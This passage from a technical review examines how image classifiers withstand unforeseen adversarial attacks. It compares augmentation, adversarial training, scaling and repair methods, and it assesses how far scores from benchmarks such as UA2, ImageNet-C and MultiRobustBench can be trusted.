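Mild adversarial training, like these augmentation methods, barely lowers accuracy on undistorted pictures, although Kang and colleagues count the small loss as an advantage of augmentation over adversarial training. Training on L2 attacks of size 150 lowered this accuracy only from 86.7% to 86.6% and reached an mUAR of 27.1, higher than AugMix's. The comparison is rough because the networks in the table had learned all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and Kang and colleagues ignored 900 of the outputs. Augmentation has a clearer advantage in computation because it needs no attack steps.

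On the 2023 suite, augmentation alone improves robustness only slightly. A standard ResNet-50 has a UA2 of 1.6, and AugMix raises it to 3.5. CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training picture into another and mixes their labels in proportion, reaches 6.1, with nearly two-thirds of its gain coming from the Elastic and Wood attacks. Combining augmentations can lower the score. DeepAugment, which distorts training pictures by running them through randomly altered image-processing networks, scores 3.0 alone but 1.8 with AugMix.

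Augmentation is much more useful as an addition to adversarial training. PixMix blends training pictures with intricate images such as fractals. Kaufmann and colleagues combined it with L∞ training on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Accuracy, undistorted | UA2 |
|---|---|---|
| PixMix alone | 95.1 | 15.0 |
| L∞, 4/255 | 89.3 | 37.3 |
| L∞, 4/255, with PixMix | 91.4 | 45.1 |
| L∞, 8/255 | 84.3 | 41.4 |
| L∞, 8/255, with PixMix | 87.1 | 47.4 |

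PixMix improves both robustness to held-out attacks and accuracy on undistorted pictures at both training sizes, which few of the other methods do. A network trained at 4/255 with PixMix is more robust than one trained at 8/255 without it, and is seven points more accurate on undistorted pictures. However, a picture blended with a fractal looks a little like one covered in coloured polygons or stripes, so PixMix may be preparing the network for the Kaleidoscope and Gabor attacks in particular. The suite's rules don't exclude random alterations that resemble the test attacks. Separate scores for each attack would show how much of the gain comes from this resemblance.

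### Larger networks and more data

In 2020, Kang and colleagues found that larger networks were hardly more robust than small ones. The mUAR was 12.8 for the very small SqueezeNet, 12.0 for ResNet-18, 13.2 for ResNet-50 and 13.4 for the much larger ResNeXt-101. Training the ResNeXt-101 on about a billion images, a thousand times the usual number, raised its score to 19.0. The largest part of this gain came from fog, where the score rose from 14.1 to 26.2, while the score on JPEG rose only from 1.8 to 1.9. AugMix improved a ResNet-50 more than the extra images improved the ResNeXt-101.

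Size and pretraining matter more in the 2023 results. Kaufmann and colleagues compared two generations of ConvNeXt without any adversarial training:

| Parameters | UA2, ConvNeXt V1 | UA2, ConvNeXt V2 |
|---|---|---|
| About 28 million | 5.1 | 9.8 |
| 89 million | 9.7 | 14.9 |
| 198 million | 10.6 | 19.1 |

The second version adds a new normalisation layer and self-supervised pretraining, in which the network learns to fill in hidden parts of unlabelled pictures before it learns any classes. The smallest V2 network matches a V1 network three times its size. Because V2 introduced both changes at once, this comparison can't separate their effects.

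The gains from size soon shrink. ConvNeXt-V2-huge, the largest of the family, has a UA2 of only 17.7, compared with 19.1 for the 198-million-parameter network. (The main text lists the smaller network's 19.1 as the score of ConvNeXt-V2-huge.) Extra labelled data also added little robustness at this scale. Pretraining the 198-million-parameter network on a larger version of ImageNet, with about 22,000 classes, raised its ordinary accuracy from 85.8% to 87.3% but its UA2 only from 19.1 to 19.2.

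UA2 rose more than tenfold from ResNet-50 to the newer networks, though no one was trying to raise it, and Kaufmann and colleagues find this somewhat encouraging. By contrast, ordinary progress in computer vision has never done much for L∞ robustness, and these ConvNeXts still misclassify every image under an L∞ attack.

The highest UA2 they report on ImageNet is 27.7, for DINOv2 ViT-large, a vision transformer with large-scale self-supervised pretraining. Its apparent resistance to L∞ attacks vanished under a stronger attack, so its UA2 may be inflated too. Its lead over the L∞-trained ViT-base, which has a UA2 of 25.8, comes entirely from the Kaleidoscope attack, under which DINOv2 classifies 46.2% of images correctly and the ViT-base 8.1%. Over the other seven attacks, the ViT-base averages 28.3% and DINOv2 25.1%.

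Pretraining and adversarial training seem to protect against different distortions. ConvNeXt-V2-large, which had no adversarial training, does better than the L∞-trained ConvNeXt-base under Elastic, Glitch, Kaleidoscope, Pixel and Gabor, but worse under JPEG, Snow and Wood. A network that matched the better of the two on every attack would have a UA2 of 29.0, the highest on ImageNet, but would still misclassify about seven in ten images.

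On CIFAR-10, adversarial training benefits greatly from more data. With the much larger set of synthetic images mentioned earlier, L∞ training at 4/255 gains 14 points of UA2 and some clean accuracy. Adversarially trained networks tend to memorise their training images, and a larger set makes that harder. The gain in UA2 is larger than the one from PixMix and brings ordinary L∞ training level with the Meta Noise Generator.

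### Repairing a network when a new attack appears

Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, doubt that any single network will withstand every attack people may invent. They want developers to design defences that keep some accuracy when a new attack appears and can be updated quickly to restore the rest, without losing protection against older attacks.

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on L2 attacks, then introduced Xiao's warp, L∞ and recolouring one after another, with ten passes of fine-tuning for each. Fine-tuning against one attack can reduce robustness to others. When they fine-tuned the L2-trained network on both L2 and the warp, using the more harmful version of each image, accuracy under the warp rose from 2.1% to 58.7%, but accuracy under L∞, which had not yet been introduced, fell from 28.4% to 12.5%.

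Their adversarial L2 penalty reduces this damage. With the penalty in both the initial training and the repair, a network fine-tuned on the warp alone kept 21.4% accuracy under L∞ and 70.9% under recolouring, an attack it had not yet been trained on. The best repair without the penalty reached 51.1% on that attack.

By the end of the sequence, the repaired network averaged 58.9% over the four attacks after 27 hours of total training. Training from scratch with all four attacks on every image took more than 50 hours and averaged about 54%. Training from scratch with one randomly chosen attack per batch reached almost the same average in 13 hours. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training from scratch worked better than repeated repairs.

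## How far can the scores be trusted?

When an attack fails to fool a classifier, either no permitted distortion of the picture would have worked, or the attack missed one that would. The suites count both cases as correct answers, so a published robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true one, and a better search can lower the published figure but not raise it.

### Doubts about the search

Kang and colleagues found Elastic harder to optimise than their other attacks, and in the transfer study they were not sure that PGD had found the worst warp. They later compared 50 attack steps with 200 and got nearly the same accuracies, but PGD could still have missed the worst warp, because extra steps would also make little difference if the search had got stuck.

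The 2020 attacks were also weaker because they aimed for one random wrong class per picture. Making a classifier label a beagle as a teapot is usually harder than making it label the beagle as a basset hound, so an attacker who accepts any wrong label should push accuracy below the 2020 figures.

### The DINOv2 re-test

DINOv2 ViT-large has the highest UA2 on ImageNet (27.7). It also kept 15.3% accuracy under an ordinary L∞ attack of size 4/255, although it was not trained to resist attacks. This result surprised Kaufmann and colleagues, so they attacked the model again with two components of AutoAttack, a collection of attacks that Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020.

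Both components use Auto-PGD. Plain PGD takes steps of a fixed length, whereas Auto-PGD starts with long steps and checks from time to time whether the loss is still rising. If progress has stalled, it halves the step and goes back to the most damaging picture found so far. The first component, APGD-CE, keeps the usual cross-entropy loss. The second, APGD-T, aims at several wrong classes in turn and replaces the loss with

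−(z_y − z_t) / (z₁ − (z₃ + z₄)/2)

Here z_y is the network's score for the true class, z_t is its score for the target class, and z₁, z₃ and z₄ are its highest, third-highest and fourth-highest scores. Suppose the scores are 12, 9, 6 and 4, with the true class first and the target second. The loss is −3/7, or about −0.43, and multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't change it. By contrast, the same multiplication shrinks the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the true class's score from about 0.05 in size to about 10⁻¹³, which a computer may round to zero. High confidence alone can therefore leave plain PGD without a usable gradient.

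These are the accuracies on ImageNet, in percent:

| Network | L∞ size | Plain PGD | APGD-CE | APGD-CE and APGD-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, L∞-trained | 2/255 | 46.8 | 46.2 | 43.6 |
| ResNet-50, L∞-trained | 4/255 | 38.9 | 37.9 | 33.8 |
| ResNet-50, L∞-trained | 8/255 | 23.9 | 22.6 | 18.4 |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 2/255 | 16.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 4/255 | 15.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 8/255 | 14.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 |

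The stronger attacks lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy by three to six points, depending on the perturbation size, and reduced DINOv2's to zero. Most of DINOv2's drop came with APGD-CE, which uses the same loss function as plain PGD, so the main problem with plain PGD was probably its fixed steps. On the hundred-class subset, APGD-CE still left DINOv2 with 17.3% accuracy at size 4/255, and only the targeted attack brought it to zero.

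The plain PGD column alone gives reason to doubt DINOv2's score. Quadrupling the perturbation limit from 2/255 to 8/255 halves the ResNet-50's accuracy but lowers DINOv2's by only 2.3 points. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner listed this pattern as a sign that an attack is failing because the network's gradient is obscured, not because the network is robust. On the hundred-class subset at 8/255, plain PGD ranks DINOv2 above the ResNet-50, with accuracies of 37.7% and 15.7%, but the stronger attacks reverse that order, reducing the accuracies to 0% and 13.6%.

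Results for DINO, an older relative of DINOv2, also give no reason to expect real L∞ robustness. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) reports that DINO's accuracy on ImageNet ranges from about 26% to 0.1% across five configurations of PGD and is zero under a Carlini-Wagner attack. In the same comparison, the accuracy of an ordinary supervised network ranges from about 35% to 0.3% under PGD.

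### What this implies for the top of the ranking

All eight core attacks use plain PGD with fixed steps, so DINOv2's UA2 may be inflated in the same way. The JPEG result looks particularly doubtful. DINOv2 has 14.3% accuracy under JPEG, close to its 15.3% under plain L∞ PGD. The other networks without adversarial training in Kaufmann and colleagues' detailed list have between 0% and 0.2% under JPEG.

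If the JPEG accuracy were really zero, DINOv2's UA2 would be 25.9, barely above the L∞-trained ViT-base's 25.8. But stronger attacks would presumably lower the ViT-base's score too. The L∞-trained ResNet-50 lost 13% of its accuracy in the re-test at 4/255. If the ViT-base lost the same share under every core attack, its UA2 would be 22.4. DINOv2 would then stay ahead as long as it lost less than about 19% of its reported UA2.

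Nobody can tell from the published results which of the two is more robust. Kaufmann and colleagues ran the stronger search only on ordinary L∞ attacks, and they suggest that future work use AutoAttack instead of plain PGD as a comparison. In principle, Auto-PGD could also run the core attacks by adjusting their settings instead of the pixels, because those settings have to stay within an L2 or L∞ limit, just as pixel changes do in an ordinary attack.

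The doubt is smaller for adversarially trained networks, if the ResNet-50 is typical of them. The re-test is less informative about networks that do well without adversarial training, such as the ConvNeXt-V2 family. Plain PGD already reduces their L∞ accuracy to zero, so they show no sign of gradient masking under that attack, but PGD may still miss the worst wood rings or polygons.

### What the other checks can detect

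UA2 hardly changes when the attacks start from different random settings. The score is therefore repeatable, but this is only weak evidence that the search is thorough.

Suppose a test applies eight attacks to 50,000 pictures, which makes 400,000 combinations of picture and attack, and in a tenth of them the attack has an even chance of succeeding, depending on where it starts. The successes and failures would nearly balance out in each run, so UA2 would have a standard deviation of only 0.025 points. But an attacker who ran every attack five times and kept the worst result for each combination would succeed in about 31 out of 32 of these cases, which would lower UA2 by 4.7 points. To detect this, testers need to count the pictures that survive every run instead of comparing the averages of separate runs.

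Random search left 74.1% accuracy where PGD left 7.2%, so gradients help the attack a great deal. But random search is too weak an attack to show how much damage PGD misses. Kaufmann and colleagues also don't name the network they used for this comparison. It can't have been the ResNet-50 from their other tests. That network's accuracy averaged 56.4% after a single random draw of the settings, and trying 1,000 draws should leave accuracy no higher than trying one.

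Their transfer experiment provides a better check. They computed distortions against each of four networks and tested them on the other three. If distortions computed against another network lowered a network's accuracy more than those computed against it directly, the direct search would clearly be failing. This didn't happen for any of the four networks under any of the eight attacks. For example, direct attacks left a ConvNeXt-V2-tiny with 12.2% accuracy on average, while distortions computed against the other networks left it with 65.3% to 67.7%. DINOv2 was not among the four.

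(The same figures show how much the scores depend on white-box access. An attacker who had to borrow distortions from another network would fool the ConvNeXt-V2-tiny on few pictures that it would otherwise label correctly.)

### When published scores disagree

In the transfer experiment, direct attacks left the standard ResNet-50 with an average accuracy of 13.2% over the eight core attacks, although its UA2 elsewhere in the same paper is 1.6. That gap is too wide to be sampling error, even with only 1,000 pictures. Weaker attack settings might explain it, but the ConvNeXt-V2-tiny's scores differ much less, at 12.2 in this experiment and 9.8 in the main results, and the ranking of the two networks reverses. The ResNet-50 may have come from a different training run, or the settings may have changed in a way that mattered more for one network than for the other.

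Scores from different teams can differ by nearly as much. The CIFAR-10 results of Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues are ten points apart from those of Kaufmann and colleagues.

The 2023 paper also has smaller internal inconsistencies. The standard ResNet-50 has a UA2 of 1.6 in one table and 1.0 in another, and DINOv2's is given as both 27.7 and 27.2. The L∞ perturbation size used to train the ConvNeXt-base is 4/255 in one place and 8/255 in another. A one-point difference between two networks is meaningful if one team tested both with the same code, but differences of several points between papers are not reliable.

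### Worst cases or ordinary damage?

The suites are supposed to measure how a classifier copes with distortions that an attacker has optimised against it. Some of the distortions do a lot of damage before any optimisation, and a low score can then mean that the classifier simply can't cope with coloured shapes or stripes. Kaufmann and colleagues tested the core attacks both with random settings and with optimised ones. These are the accuracies for two of the networks on the same 1,000 pictures:

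| Attack | ResNet-50, random | ResNet-50, optimised | ConvNeXt-V2-tiny, random | ConvNeXt-V2-tiny, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2 | | 82.1 | |
| Kaleidoscope | 6.3 | 4.3 | 60.7 | 3.5 |
| Gabor | 47.7 | 30.4 | 72.8 | 34.2 |
| Wood | 55.7 | 30.8 | 74.4 | 22.3 |
| Glitch | 55.8 | 10.0 | 69.7 | 7.4 |
| Elastic | 62.8 | 22.2 | 75.2 | 23.2 |
| Pixel | 74.1 | 4.8 | 81.5 | 6.0 |
| JPEG | 74.3 | 0.0 | 82.2 | 0.0 |
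| Snow | 74.8 | 3.1 | 81.4 | 0.6 |
| **Mean** | **56.4** | **13.2** | **74.7** | **12.2** |

For the ResNet-50, random polygons account for 97% of the accuracy lost under Kaleidoscope, and random stripes account for 61% of the loss under Gabor. Random distortion accounts for 44% of the loss under Wood, 30% under Glitch, 23% under Elastic, and 2% or less under Pixel, JPEG and Snow. Over all eight attacks, about 30% of the accuracy loss would have occurred without any attacker.

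The same attack can test different things in different networks. Kaleidoscope mainly tests how well the ResNet-50 handles ordinary damage, but it is a true adversarial test for the ConvNeXt-V2-tiny, which copes with most random polygons and fails only once the attacker has optimised them.

This also affects the top of the ranking, where DINOv2 leads the L∞-trained ViT-base because of Kaleidoscope. An L∞-trained Swin-small correctly labelled only 10.2% of pictures with random polygons on them. If the ViT-base is similar, random polygons alone left it little accuracy for the attack to reduce, and DINOv2's lead may come largely from a better tolerance of random clutter. Scoring each network on unoptimised distortions would test this, and requires one forward pass per picture instead of 90 attack steps.

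### Comparison with ImageNet-C

ImageNet-C, the benchmark of random corruptions, offers another way to separate worst cases from ordinary damage. Its main score is the mean corruption error. For each type of corruption, it divides a network's error by that of AlexNet, an image network from 2012, and then averages the results and multiplies by 100. Lower is better. Kaufmann and colleagues compared this score with both versions of the core attacks for six ResNet-50s:

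| Training | Mean corruption error | Mean accuracy, random settings | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.7 | 55.2 | 1.6 |
| AugMix | 65.7 | 59.1 | 3.5 |
| DeepAugment | 61.1 | 60.2 | 3.0 |
| Mixup | 69.2 | 59.9 | 4.8 |
| L2, size 5 | 89.0 | 43.2 | 13.9 |
| L∞, size 8/255 | 85.1 | 40.6 | 10.0 |

The network trained with AugMix does much better than the L2-trained one on ImageNet-C and much worse on UA2. Someone choosing between them by corruption error would pick the one an attacker can fool more often.

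Kaufmann and colleagues write in the table's caption that ImageNet-C results correlate with accuracy under the optimised attacks, but in the main text they write that the correlation is with accuracy under the unoptimised ones, which use random settings. The numbers support the main text. Across the six networks, corruption error on ImageNet-C has a correlation of −0.93 with accuracy under the unoptimised attacks, so networks that do well on one test tend to do well on the other. Its correlation with UA2, the accuracy under optimised attacks, is +0.82, so networks with more errors on ImageNet-C tend to have higher UA2.

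The positive correlation is based on only six networks and comes from the contrast between the two adversarially trained networks and the other four. It doesn't mean that a developer has to give up one kind of robustness to gain the other, since all three augmentation methods improve both scores over standard training, though they improve UA2 only slightly. The earlier experiments on a hundred-class version of ImageNet-C support this, since mild adversarial training generally helped against random corruptions and only strong training often hurt.

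UA2, the average over the core attacks, is mainly a worst-case score, despite the inclusion of Kaleidoscope. A developer who expects an opponent will learn more from it than from ImageNet-C, which is more useful for testing whether a camera will work in real snow.

### Predicting the ninth attack

The suite measures a classifier's accuracy against eight known attacks to predict how it will do against others, so the prediction would be uncertain even if every measurement were exact. Treating the eight as a random sample of all the attacks people might invent gives a rough estimate of this uncertainty. They aren't a random sample, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

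ConvNeXt-V2-large has a UA2 of 19.2, and the usual formula for the mean of eight values gives a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 30. DINOv2 leads the L∞-trained ViT-base by 1.9 points, with an interval of roughly 19 points in either direction. The suite is therefore almost no help in predicting which of these two models would do better against a ninth attack.

Larger effects can be trusted more. L2 training raises a ResNet-50's accuracy under all eight attacks, by 12.3 points on average, with an interval of about 2 to 23. This kind of training would probably help against most similar new attacks.

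A theorem from Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues explains why testing on more pictures doesn't help. For two attacks and the same network,

loss under attack 1 − loss under attack 2 ≤ M · (R₁ + R₂) + D

R₁ and R₂ measure how far each attack can move the network's output from its output on the undistorted picture, averaged over the test pictures. M is the most the loss can change when the output moves by one unit, and D allows for the limited number of test pictures. For a loss between 0 and 1, 10,000 pictures and 95% confidence, D is only about 0.014. If attack 2 is in the suite, a tester can also estimate R₂. But for an attack that nobody has invented yet, R₁ is unknown, so the bound cannot be calculated.

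### When the attacks are public

The suites rely on developers not to train on the test attacks, and no version keeps a hidden set to check whether they did. Developers can also fit a defence to the core attacks without training on them, for example by trying twenty versions and publishing the one with the highest UA2. Each such choice may be harmless, but after years of them the attacks would no longer be unforeseen in any useful sense.

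Dai, Xiang and colleagues have a more basic objection to this way of testing, which also applies to the usual Lp tests. They describe it as a single-round game in which the defender trains and releases a network, the attacker attacks it, and the defender loses if the error is above some tolerable level. In practice, the defender can still respond, so the researchers want defences that developers can update quickly. UA2 roughly measures how much accuracy a network keeps under a new attack, but not how long it takes to recover or how much of its old robustness it loses in the process.

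How a defender can respond to a new attack also depends on who discovers it. A research group may publish it, a company's own security team may find it, or an attacker may discover it and keep it secret. If the attack is published, the defender can run the code on training pictures and retrain the network. When an attacker keeps it secret, the defender may see only the distorted pictures as they arrive, without their correct labels or the originals. If a defence learned from those pictures, the attacker could also poison it by sending misleading ones.

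A real attacker can also combine distortions, for example by warping a picture and then adding snow. Dai, Xiang and colleagues consider performance against the worst attack, or the worst combination of attacks, a more realistic measure for security than an average. The suites score each attack separately. Adding combinations would require choosing new distortion sizes and testing them on people again, because a picture that people can still recognise after a medium warp or medium snow may be unrecognisable after both.

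One way to test how well defences recover is to introduce attacks in a fixed order and measure accuracy before and after each update. However, the order may suit one defence better than another, and the score would also have to include the time each update takes. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues later used two sequences of four attacks, which reduces the dependence on one order without removing it.

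### A leaderboard that can grow

*MultiRobustBench*, the CIFAR-10 leaderboard from Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, handles some of these problems differently. It lets developers train on the test attacks and lists what share of its 180 combinations of attack and strength each defence was trained on. The defence with the highest average score, a version of the Meta Noise Generator, was trained on 8.84% of them. Readers can judge how far a result reflects unforeseen attacks, if developers report their training honestly.

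The leaderboard also uses stronger searches for its Lp attacks, including the targeted attack that reduced DINOv2's accuracy to zero. It accepts only networks that are deterministic, have non-zero gradients and don't run their own optimisation while classifying. These conditions exclude some defences that would interfere with a gradient-based attack, but a network like DINOv2 could meet all of them and still defeat plain PGD.

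Reporting the worst case next to the average changes some conclusions about training. When Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues ran perceptual adversarial training for longer, the average score generally rose while the worst-case score fell, because the networks became more vulnerable to elastic attacks. Adding a million synthetic training images raised the average to 69.14, higher than that of any defence on the leaderboard, but hardly changed the worst case. Every defence on the leaderboard did worse than random guessing in the worst case.

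Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues planned to keep adding new and stronger attacks as they appeared, which would stop developers from tuning their defences to a fixed list. But testing the original 16 defences against each new type of attack at 20 strengths requires 320 more tests. Scoring them also requires 60 more reference networks trained on the new attack, three for each strength. Adding the attack then changes every average on the leaderboard.
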